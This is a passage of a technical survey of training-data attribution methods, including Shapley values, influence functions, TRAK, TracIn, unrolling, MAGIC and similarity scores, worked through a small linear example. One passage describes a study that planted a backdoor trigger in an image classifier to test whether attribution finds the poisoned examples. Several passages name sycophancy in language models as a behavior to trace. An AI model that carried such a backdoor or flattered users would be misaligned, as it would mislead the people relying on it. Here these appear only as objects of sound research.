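Ghorbani and Zou brought this method to machine learning in 2019 as Data Shapley, where v(S) is the performance on held-out data of a model trained on S. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on every subset, which for 1,000 examples means more than 10³⁰⁰ models. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders of the examples and averaged what each example added. Even that takes far too many training runs for a large language model.

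In-run Data Shapley avoids retraining by dividing up the credit for each step of a single run. At a given step, v(S) is how much the query's loss would fall if the step used only the examples S from its batch. For a small step, this is roughly a sum in which example i contributes η∇L(q)·∇L(i), the step size times the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient. A more exact version includes curvature, which makes the examples in a batch interact, and splits each interaction equally between the two examples involved. An example's total over all steps describes the actual run, with every other step held fixed, so it doesn't show how later training would have made up for a missing example. If two copies arrive at different steps, the earlier one may get most of the credit because it left the model little to learn from the later one. Most people would judge Suzy and Billy the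 same way, but neither removal effects nor the original Data Shapley assigns credit like this.

The main objection to Shapley values is that a fair division of credit may not predict the result of any intervention. In the four-example model, A's Shapley value is 11/36, but adding or removing A changes the output by 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6, depending on which other examples are present. The values for A and A′ add up to 11/18, but removing both lowers the output by only 1/2. Efficiency guarantees a correct sum only for the whole dataset.

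Copies also affect the division in a way that is hard to call fair. Without A′ in the data, A would have a Shapley value of 5/12. Adding the copy lowers A's value to 11/36 but raises the combined value of the two to 11/18. If a company paid contributors by Shapley value, someone could earn more by submitting the same text twice. Shapley values may still be a sensible basis for payment once duplicates are removed, but a developer who wants to know the effect of deleting examples has to measure that effect directly.

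### Adding up individual scores

Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. As Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, this makes the most influential group easy to find. If scores add, the most influential set of 100 examples is the 100 with the highest scores. Otherwise one would have to search through combinations, and a million examples form about 500 billion pairs alone.

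Adding the individual scores gives too small a total because each score is measured with the rest of the group still in place. Removing A has an effect of 1/6, and then removing A′ from what is left has an effect of 1/3, so removing both has an effect of 1/2. The individual score for A′ is only 1/6. When examples depend on each other, the sum is too large instead. Halpern describes a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and someone also drops a match. Removing either one prevents the whole fire, so the individual effects add up to two fires. Similarly, if a model lies only because one example taught it a false claim and another taught it to repeat such claims, adding the two removal effects would count the same lie twice.

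Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate removal effects without retraining. They have a further source of error because they use the curvature on the full dataset, and removing examples flattens the loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins compare them with a Newton step, which uses the curvature that remains after the whole group is removed. The Newton step is much more accurate, but it has to be recomputed for every group. Their rescaled influence function is a compromise that takes a Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In the four-example model the loss is quadratic, so a Newton step is exact and we can compare the methods directly.

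| Score | A alone | Sum for A and A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Removal effect or rescaled influence function | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Datamodel weight, from subsets of two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 11/36 | 11/18 |
| Actual effect of retraining | 1/6 | 1/2 |

No method that adds scores could match the last row. Since A and A′ are identical, they should have the same score. That score would have to be 1/6 to predict the effect of removing one and 1/4 to predict the effect of removing both.

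Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the methods on five classification tasks with images, text and audio, using logistic regression, a simple model that they could refit exactly. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, sometimes at random and sometimes in clusters of similar examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version came close in nearly every case. Their theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled sum and the Newton step, assuming that any two examples affect mostly different directions in parameter space. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed. Exact copies such as A and A′ violate the assumption as badly as possible. The clusters in the experiments were evidently varied enough for the rescaled sum to be accurate, but it may not be accurate for a web corpus with thousands of copies of one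 passage.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores whole subsets instead. A subset's score is the information about the query's output that would be lost without it, measured as the increase in entropy, or uncertainty. Finding the best subset exactly is still impractical, so a faster version picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty, which keeps near-duplicates from filling the list. In the four-example model, the first example on input (1, 0) reduces the variance of f(q) from 1 to 1/2, and its copy reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3. The information gained is half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new, which is 0.35 for the first example and 0.20 for the copy.

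The same paper tested whether the method finds the right examples by planting a backdoor in an image classifier. Fifty training images in each of ten classes had a small pattern in one corner and a wrong label, so the classifier learned to give the wrong label whenever the pattern appeared. The information-loss score ranked all 50 relevant images in its top 50, while a leading influence-function method found about 6% of them and TRAK found about 1%. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation for these low rates. Any one of 50 interchangeable images is dispensable, but a plain similarity score, which ignores interactions between training examples, still found 98.5% of them.

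The information score ignores labels, which is a drawback for tracing behavior. B gets the same score as A, even though B pushes the output down and A pushes it up. In a search for the causes of sycophancy, examples of giving in and examples of standing firm could rank equally high, and telling them apart would require a separate measure.

Near-duplicates also make rankings unstable. *SCARV* (2026) reports that very similar texts can get noticeably different scores when only the random seed changes. In one test on pairs of sentences, with each example scored by its loss, rankings from different seeds had a Spearman correlation of 0.33. Taking the median score over five seeds raised it to 0.63, and also pooling the scores within clusters of similar examples raised it to 0.64. On another dataset, pooling made the rankings slightly less stable than the median alone. Most of the improvement therefore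 came from combining scores across seeds. But even a stable ranking of individual examples doesn't predict what would happen if the whole cluster were removed.

### When every small set is dispensable

Suppose the training set contains B, M and n copies of A instead of two. The output is then f(q) = n/(n + 2), and removing one copy of A lowers it by 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Copies of A | f(q) | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing half | Effect of removing all |
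|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.019 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

More copies make the behavior stronger and each copy less important. With 100 copies, the effects of removing each one individually add up to only 2% of the effect of removing them all. On the yes-or-no measure, with the cut-off at 0.3, the model still shows the behavior after any 99 of them are deleted. Each copy therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/100. Its Shapley value on the original measure is about 0.01. These values show that the copies matter, but they don't identify any example worth deleting.

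A behavior like this has a diffuse cause, meaning that it survives every small removal. If removing a few examples would eliminate the behavior, its cause is concentrated. Chockler and Halpern also use "diffuse" for the 11–0 election, where no single vote made a difference. By the removal notion, no single example is responsible for the model's giving way, although the data as a whole are, because a model trained without any of the copies would not do it. Real corpora rarely contain so many exact copies after cleaning, but paraphrases and texts with a common attitude can have much the same effect. They also distort memorization scores that compare models trained with and without one copy of a passage. Sycophancy may well have a diffuse cause, since a model could pick it up from countless polite conversations.

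If deleting an example doesn't change the behavior, we therefore still don't know whether that example was enough to teach it. Removing one copy of A leaves the yes-or-no behavior unchanged, and so does removing M. One way to tell these cases apart is to train on the suspect examples without the others that might teach the same thing. A produces the behavior in that test and M does not.

Even when all the copies have been identified, changing them may work better than deleting them. With 100 copies of A and a cut-off of 0.3, deletion works only once all 100 are gone, while changing the label from 1 to 0 works after 70 copies. Adding new examples labeled 0 also works, but takes 232 of them. Redundancy could also be why rewriting worked so much better than deletion for Luo and colleagues.

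## Influence estimated from gradients

Retraining a large model once per training document takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate removal effects from gradients instead. The oldest such estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how strongly one data point affects a fitted model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Instead of removing an example, one can change how much it counts in training by a tiny amount. This changes the trained model only slightly, and calculus can predict the change without another training run.

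### From a small change in weight to a score

Write the training loss as a sum, L(θ) = Σ ℓᵢ(θ) plus any penalty, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Give example k a little extra weight ε and minimize

L(θ) + ε ℓₖ(θ).

Call the minimum θ(ε). Then θ(0) is the ordinary trained model, and ε = −1 removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Since this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

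H θ′(0) + ∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. By the chain rule, the behavior measure changes at the rate

dB/dε = −∇B · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ.

This is the influence of example k on the query. It also estimates the removal effect R(q, k), because removing one unit of weight should lower B by about as much as adding one would raise it.

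The vector −∇ℓₖ points in the direction in which example k pushes the parameters, and its length is the strength of the push. H⁻¹ converts this push into a movement of the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, the same push moves them less because the rest of the data holds them in place. ∇B converts the movement into a change in behavior, which is zero if B doesn't depend on the parameters that moved.

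Papers differ on the sign of the score. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) omit the minus sign because they measure how much the query's loss would rise if the training example were removed. A positive score therefore marks a helpful example in their convention, but in the one used here, if B is a loss, it marks an example that raised the loss.

In the four-example model, H is 4 along w₁ and 10 along w₂, and the two weights don't interact. At the trained weights (1/2, 9/10), the gradient of A's loss along w₁ is w₁ − 1 = −1/2, and ∇B, the gradient of f(q), is 1. A's influence on f(q) is therefore −1 × 1/4 × (−1/2) = +1/8, and its copy A′ has the same influence. The gradient of B's loss is +1/2, so its influence is −1/8. M's gradient lies entirely along w₂, so its influence is zero.

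These scores have the right signs, but the true removal effects are 1/6 and −1/6. When A's weight changes by ε, the minimum moves to w₁ = (2 + ε)/(4 + ε). The slope at ε = 0 is 1/8, so a straight line predicts an output of 3/8 at ε = −1, which removes A. The actual output is 1/3 because the curve gets steeper as A loses weight. A supplies one of the four units of curvature, so the remaining data constrains w₁ less after A is removed.

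That share, 1/4, is A's leverage. For a linear model with squared error, the leverage of an example with input x is x·H⁻¹·x. Dividing A's influence by one minus its leverage gives (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6, the exact removal effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions are based on this correction. The correction is much larger for M, which has a leverage of 9/10. On the query (0, 1), M's influence is only 0.09, but removing M lowers the output by 0.9. Dividing 0.09 by 1/10 gives the correct value of 0.9.

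Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the two scores nearly agree when there are many more examples than parameters, or when a strong penalty supplies most of the curvature. The scores differ more when there are few examples relative to the model's size, as is usual in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers added a mislabeled test image to an image classifier's training set. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing that image would change the model's prediction for it, and the rescaled scores came much closer.

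Rescaling one example at a time still underestimates the effect of groups such as A and A′. Their separate scores add up to 1/4 before rescaling and 1/3 after, but the true effect of removing both is 1/2, which is their combined push of 1 divided by the remaining curvature of 2.

### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

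The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product −∇B·∇ℓₖ and treats every direction in parameter space as equally easy to move in. Most other methods start from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H built from first derivatives that never has negative curvature. To make this matrix invertible, they add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

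K-FAC keeps the full parameter space but assumes that the curvature has a simple structure. It treats layers as independent, and within each layer it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the output. Each layer's block of the Hessian then factors into two much smaller matrices. One layer of GPT2-small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its block has about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 10 million between them. A variant, EK-FAC, corrects the size of the curvature along each eigenvector of the K-FAC approximation, but needs another pass over the data. Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with much smaller models, saw no clear benefit from the correction and used plain K-FAC.

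Another approach compresses the gradients. A random projection maps each gradient to a much shorter vector while roughly preserving dot products, and the program can store the short vectors and reuse them for later queries. Li, Le and colleagues found that longer projections give clearly better attributions, but memory for the curvature matrix limits them to about 100,000 numbers per layer. They also found that reading stored gradients took about 96% of the time for a batch of queries. Their method, LoRIF, stores each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices and keeps only the main directions of curvature. In one comparison, this cut the time for 1,000 queries against 233,000 training passages from 211 seconds to 7. These reductions let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model.

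TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, also uses projected gradients. It first replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, so the gradient of the output on an example plays the role of that example's input. It then projects these gradients to k dimensions and applies a formula for linear models:

score of example i = rᵢ φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ.

Here φᵢ and φ(q) are the projected gradients of the model's output on example i and on the query q, and Φ is the matrix of all the φᵢ. The factor rᵢ measures the model's remaining error on the example, which for squared loss is the label minus the output. A fuller version of the formula divides by one minus the leverage, as the rescaled influence function does. In practice, TRAK also averages over several trained models and sets small scores to zero.

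Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step adds. The formula for linear models adds little, but the error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence it is meant to estimate. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact order of the training examples, though it does separate strong influences from weak ones if the projection is long enough. For a model with d parameters, projecting to length k multiplies the score of an example identical to the query by about k/d. It multiplies the scores of unrelated examples by about √(k/d), which is a smaller reduction, so with a short projection the identical example can become hard to distinguish from unrelated ones.

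In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues found that the weakest related examples (the bottom 5%) had 1.66 times as much true influence as the strongest unrelated ones (the top 5%). The ratio fell to 1.49 after the linear approximation, and to 1.42, 1.11, 0.89 and 0.42 with projections to 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the parameters. The theorems cover models with fewer parameters than examples, while fine-tuned language models usually have far more parameters than examples. Still, the theorems suggest that TRAK is better suited to finding a near-exact source of an output than to ranking thousands of loosely related conversations, none of which stands out.

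### Networks that have not reached a minimum

The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and that retraining finds the same minimum. Neural networks usually break these assumptions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and developers stop training long before the gradient reaches zero.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence scores on a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to classify iris flowers from a few measurements, then compared each example's influence score with the effect of further training without that example. The two rankings of the examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation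 from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it can't explain these drops.

But the tests were narrow. In the iris experiments, Basu and colleagues examined only the test flower with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training examples. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they found the retraining results themselves were noisy. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, later reexamined the experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions. Random variation between runs, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged out, also explains part of the problem.

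Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation. They split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- retraining starts from random parameters, while influence functions describe a change near the trained ones;
- damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones;
- retraining an unfinished model also changes it by training it for longer;
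- a straight line stands in for a curve;
- the program inverts the curvature matrix only approximately.

Across regression, image and language tasks, the first three parts made up most of the gap. The last two, the only real calculation errors, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. So the scores were mostly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining.

That question concerns what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. In the notation used here, with θ* for the parameters at which training actually stopped and fᵢ for the model's output on example i, it is the θ that minimizes

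Σ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θ*)) − ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ*|².

The Bregman divergence D measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. For squared error it is half the squared difference, and for next-token prediction it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The middle term favors parameters that raise the loss on example k, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. Without the middle term the solution would be θ*, even if training had stopped early, so the formula leaves out the effects of training for longer. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states in its appendix that influence computed with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is exact for the quantity this formula defines.

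In the four-example model, if the penalty is used as λ, the formula gives w₁ = 1/3 for A, the same as retraining. In a neural network, the formula's estimate can differ greatly from the result of retraining. A high score then means that the behavior would be weaker in a slightly altered model that has partly unlearned example k but otherwise predicts much as before. A model trained from scratch without k might still learn the behavior from other data.

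Bae and colleagues argue that their response function can serve as a gold standard, since it still helps to find mislabeled or influential examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) reports that several later studies, including one of language models, have evaluated influence estimates against it. This comparison is a fair test of the calculation, but a developer can't learn from it whether deleting the top-ranked documents before the next training run would help.

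### Adding up the pushes

Instead of assuming a minimum, one can go back over the training run. A gradient step of size η on example k changes the behavior measure by about −η∇B·∇ℓₖ. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these changes. As Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, define it, the score is a sum over saved checkpoints,

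TracIn(k, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(q; θₜ)·∇ℓ(k; θₜ),

where a positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss. TracIn doesn't require the run to reach a minimum. It does assume that the checkpoints represent the steps between them, that training used plain gradient steps, and that a push, once made, stays in the model.

The last assumption fails even in the four-example model. Suppose we train it by gradient descent from w = (0, 0), with η = 0.05 and the whole dataset in every step. After 40 steps, f(q) is within 0.0001 of 1/2. In the table, a positive score means that the example raised the output.

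| Score | A, query (1, 0) | B, query (1, 0) | M, query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product at the start | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Dot product in the final model | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| TracIn, summed over all 40 steps | 1.12 | −0.88 | 2.61 |
| Unrolled derivative after 40 steps | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.09 |
| Influence function | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.09 |
| Rescaled influence function | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0.9 |
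| Actual removal effect | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0.9 |

TracIn's totals correctly record how much each example pushed the model's output over the run. Twice A's total, plus B's total and the pushes from the penalty, equals the final output exactly. But A keeps pushing the output up after the model has settled, while B and the penalty cancel those pushes. Another 40 steps would raise A's score to about 2.1 and leave the model almost unchanged. An example's total can therefore be very different from how much the result depended on it.

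### Unrolling the training run

Unrolled differentiation also follows each push through the steps that come after it. Let rₜ be the shift in the parameters at step t for each unit of extra weight on example k. For plain gradient descent on the summed loss,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − η∇ℓₖ(θₜ),

where Hₜ is the curvature at that step and the last term appears only if the example is in the batch. The first term carries the earlier shift forward and lets later training shrink it. In the four-example model, each step keeps 80% of the earlier shift in w₁ and adds a new push from A. Near the minimum the new push is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025, so the shift settles where 20% of it equals 0.025, which is at 1/8. That is exactly the influence function.

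Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved in 2025 that this agreement is general. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the run settles at a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a component along flat directions, in which the loss has no curvature. The theorem needs several technical conditions but, unlike the usual derivation, doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. If the run settles at a saddle point instead, the derivative should grow without limit, because a tiny change in the data can send the parameters in another direction.

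In a test on the concrete-strength data, predictions from unrolling and from influence functions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes. This helps explain why influence functions can work for networks that violate the textbook assumptions. It gives less reason to trust them for language models that train on each document once and stop early, because influence functions don't account for when an example appeared, and the timing can matter a great deal in such a run.

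Even unrolling is inaccurate if its formula assumes a different training procedure from the one developers used. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients and carries momentum from one step to the next. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single update. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, at the highest learning rate they tried, the AdamW version raised the Spearman correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error grew with the learning rate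 and with the number of steps left in the run, so the examples used earliest in training are the hardest to score.

### The exact derivative of one run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the unrolled derivative exactly for one training run with all randomness fixed. It starts with the gradient of the behavior measure at the final parameters and works backward through training. At each step, it computes how much each example in the batch contributed and passes the rest of the gradient to the step before. One backward pass scores every training example for one query. To avoid storing every intermediate state, MAGIC recomputes most of them from a few saved ones.

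To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, MAGIC adds up their scores. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by dropping random sets containing 1% of the training data and retraining. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Unlike those two methods, MAGIC also predicted the size of the change almost correctly. Its accuracy fell as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because adding up scores is a linear approximation that holds only for small changes to the dataset.

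MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for every query. An average over 1,000 prompts counts as one query, so this is less of an obstacle when the question is about a single behavior. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) approximates separate scores for many queries. Because derivatives add, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so the method measures a few informative combinations and reconstructs the individual scores from them. MAGIC also needs the training run to be smooth, which many standard routines are not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand often make it smooth, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data in those steps.

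It is much less clear whether the method works for pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for the usual 32-bit number format, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient made every score finite, but the scores were still not useful. Their correlation with retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models per seed, neither is distinguishable from chance.

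Short stretches of training gave far better results. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored only the data in a 100-step window, retrained from the start of that window, and got median correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 across four windows. The gradient dot product at a single checkpoint had a correlation near zero on the same retraining runs. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 with a 400-step window, although that test also used smaller batches.

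Even accurate influence scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up far more than their share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. These patterns are therefore a safer guide for planning the next training run than the scores of individual blocks.

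### Large gradients and shared formats

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them, so an example with a very large gradient can rank high for almost any query. Such examples tend to be unusual. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions often returned outliers and high-loss images, while ranking by the cosine between gradients, which ignores length, returned images that looked like the test image.

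Researchers correct for gradient length in several ways. *FrED* (2026) describes renormalized influence, which divides the score by the size of the training example's gradient. The 2020 method RelatIF divides the score by the size of the parameter change the example causes. Sindlinger and colleagues correct for curvature, then scale the query and training gradients to length one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients as separate representations of an example. This seems right because they can produce different rankings.

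Normalizing discards the size of a push, which is part of its effect. On the query (1, 1) in the four-example model, A and M have the same cosine score, about 0.71, but removing A lowers the output by 1/6, while removing M lowers it by 9/10. A normalized score is better at finding examples that push specifically toward the query's behavior, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing an example.

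Two examples can have similar gradients because they share a format rather than content. Kim and colleagues took five benchmarks, including trivia, reading and mathematics questions, and wrote the answers to each in seven formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. They then compared the datasets' gradients using cosines corrected for noise. The cosine was about 0.4 between datasets that shared a format but not a task, and near zero between datasets that shared a task but had different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models and from early pretraining onward. If flattering replies share a typical opening, a gradient method might rank examples by that opening rather than by how flattering they are. One check is to rewrite the query in another format and see whether the same examples still rank highest.

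### Lessons the model has already learned

The gradient of an example shrinks as the model learns it. In next-token prediction, the gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. It is −0.99 when p is 0.01 and −0.01 when p is 0.99. A passage that the model now predicts almost perfectly therefore gets a score near zero, even if the model could not have predicted it without training on it. This is why M's influence is only a tenth of its removal effect. Rescaling corrects M's score completely, but doing so in a large network would require a good estimate of each example's leverage.

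Looking only at the final checkpoint makes this worse. M's dot product with the query (0, 1) is 9 at the first step and 0.9 at the end. B's gradient is zero at the start, when the output already matches its label, but clearly nonzero later. A search of the final model would miss much of M's influence and would not show that B was irrelevant at the start.

Lee and colleagues saw something similar in their arithmetic model. Among the helpful blocks, worked examples stood out most before the skill appeared, and simple arithmetic facts stood out most while it was emerging. Once the model could solve most of the problems, each kind of data had close to its ordinary share of the top scores. Yet when they restarted training from the checkpoint where the skill was just appearing and left out the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out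 random data. Someone who looked for the source of the skill only after the model had mastered it would have had little reason to suspect the worked examples. Saving checkpoints from the period when a behavior first appears is therefore more useful than estimating influence more precisely at the end of training.

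## Similarity between training examples and outputs

Similarity methods rank training examples by how closely they resemble a model's output. A passage that the model has thoroughly learned has almost no gradient, but it still resembles any output that repeats it. These methods need neither the curvature of the loss nor a record of the training run, so they take far less computation than influence functions. People can also check the results by reading them. But resemblance alone doesn't show that an example caused an output.

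### Four ways to compare texts

The simplest method counts shared words. BM25, a formula from search engines, gives a training text d the score

Σ r(t) · n(t)(k + 1) / [ n(t) + k(1 − b + b|d|/L) ],

summed over the words t in the query. Here n(t) is the number of times t occurs in d, r(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, |d| is the length of d, L is the average length of a text, and k and b are constants that the user sets. A shared rare word counts for more than a shared common one, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long texts lose most of the advantage that their length would give them.

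*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues that BM25, which ranks passages by word overlap, could match or beat influence-based methods at retrieving facts. This makes sense, since a passage that states a fact usually contains the same names as a question about it. But a corpus may state a fact in hundreds of places, and word overlap doesn't show which one the model learned it from. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its ranking would be the same for a model that had never trained on the corpus.

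Text embeddings can match passages that have no words in common. An embedding model is a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the training example's vector and the output's vector. Like BM25, it doesn't depend on the model whose behavior one wants to explain.

Hidden-state similarity does depend on that model. One feeds both texts into it, records the activations a(x) at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens, and computes their cosine similarity or dot product. The result varies with the layer and with what the model has learned to distinguish.

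A probe can be used to score training texts against a trait instead of a query. The probe is a direction v in activation space that separates texts that show the trait from texts that do not, and a training text's score is its projection v·a(x). Persona vectors are directions of this kind for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues used them in 2025 to find fine-tuning data that would give a model such a trait. Unlike a single query, a direction can cover flattering replies in many different wordings. However, Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use.

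| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | The query and a training text | A weighted count of shared words |
| Text embedding | Both texts and a separate embedding model | The cosine between two vectors |
| Hidden-state similarity | Both texts and the model under study | The cosine or dot product of their activations |
| Probe or persona vector | A training text, the model and a direction for the trait | How far the activations lie along that direction |

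### What similarity leaves out

In the four-example model the output is w·x, so the input x plays the role of the last layer's activations. Examples A, A′ and B all have a cosine of 1 with the query q = (1, 0), while M has a cosine of 0, which is correct because M has no effect on the query. But the cosine ignores labels, as the information-loss score does, so B ties with A for the highest score even though they push the output in opposite directions.

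The cosine also doesn't depend on whether the model already fits an example. Suppose we add a fifth example, C, with input (1, 0) and label 1/2, which the model already outputs. Retraining with C leaves f(q) at 1/2, so C has a removal effect of zero, but its similarity to the query is 1.

A language model's training text includes the answer, so changing the answer affects similarity, though sometimes very little. Li and colleagues changed the answers to some school science questions but kept the explanations. One question is about the length of a car key. According to the explanation, 2 inches is the better estimate and 2 feet is too long, but the altered answer is the letter for 2 feet. This example is almost the same as the correct one by any of the methods that compare two texts, even though it trains the model to give the opposite answer.

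### The update that similarity measures exactly

Li and colleagues show that a similarity score is nevertheless the exact causal effect of one particular change to a model. Take a model whose features φ(x) are fixed and whose output is f(x) = w·φ(x). Instead of the real training loss on example k, use the artificial loss −f(xₖ), which falls as the output on xₖ rises, whatever the label. Its gradient is −φ(xₖ), so one step of size η changes the weights from w to w + ηφ(xₖ). The output on the query then changes by

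[w + ηφ(xₖ)]·φ(q) − w·φ(q) = η φ(q)·φ(xₖ).

This is the dot product of the two sets of features, multiplied by a constant that is the same for all examples. It is exact because the output is linear in w. But nobody trains a model this way. In the four-example model with η = 0.1, the artificial step on B raises f(q) from 0.5 to 0.6, while a real gradient step on B lowers it to 0.45.

For a real step, Li and colleagues split the first-order effect into three factors:

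effect = −η · s(q) · K(q, xₖ) · s(k).

K(q, xₖ) measures how much a parameter change that moves the output on xₖ also moves the output on the query. In a model with fixed features, it is the dot product φ(q)·φ(xₖ). The training signal s(k) is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the model's output on that example. With squared error, it is the output minus the label, which is −1/2 for A, +1/2 for B and 0 for C. The behavior signal s(q) is the derivative of the behavior measure with respect to the output on the query. It is 1 if we ask why f(q) is so high and −1 if we ask why f(q) is so low. In a language model, both signals are vectors with one entry for each possible token. Influence functions have the same form, but with the inverse Hessian inside K.

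Similarity keeps K and drops both signals, so putting them back can test how much they matter. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 of the science questions. They had given 500 of these a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the examples of the type sought come first and about 0.1 if the order is random.

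Hidden-state similarity scored 0.100 at finding the wrong answers, no better than chance. Restoring two signals, what each example taught and which behavior was in question, raised the score to 0.984 in the best layer. For mismatched explanations, the score rose from 0.102 to 0.509. Restoring only one signal made the results worse. In the middle layers, the score for wrong answers fell to 0.052, about the lowest value possible with this mix of data, meaning that nearly all the wrong answers ranked last. The choice of layer also mattered, since the last layer reached only 0.557 even with both signals. In this test, similar features were therefore a sound starting point but useless without the two signals.

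The benefit was smaller for photographs with wrong labels. For these, the training signal raised the score from 0.218 to 0.337, where chance is 0.2, and adding the behavior signal did not raise it further.

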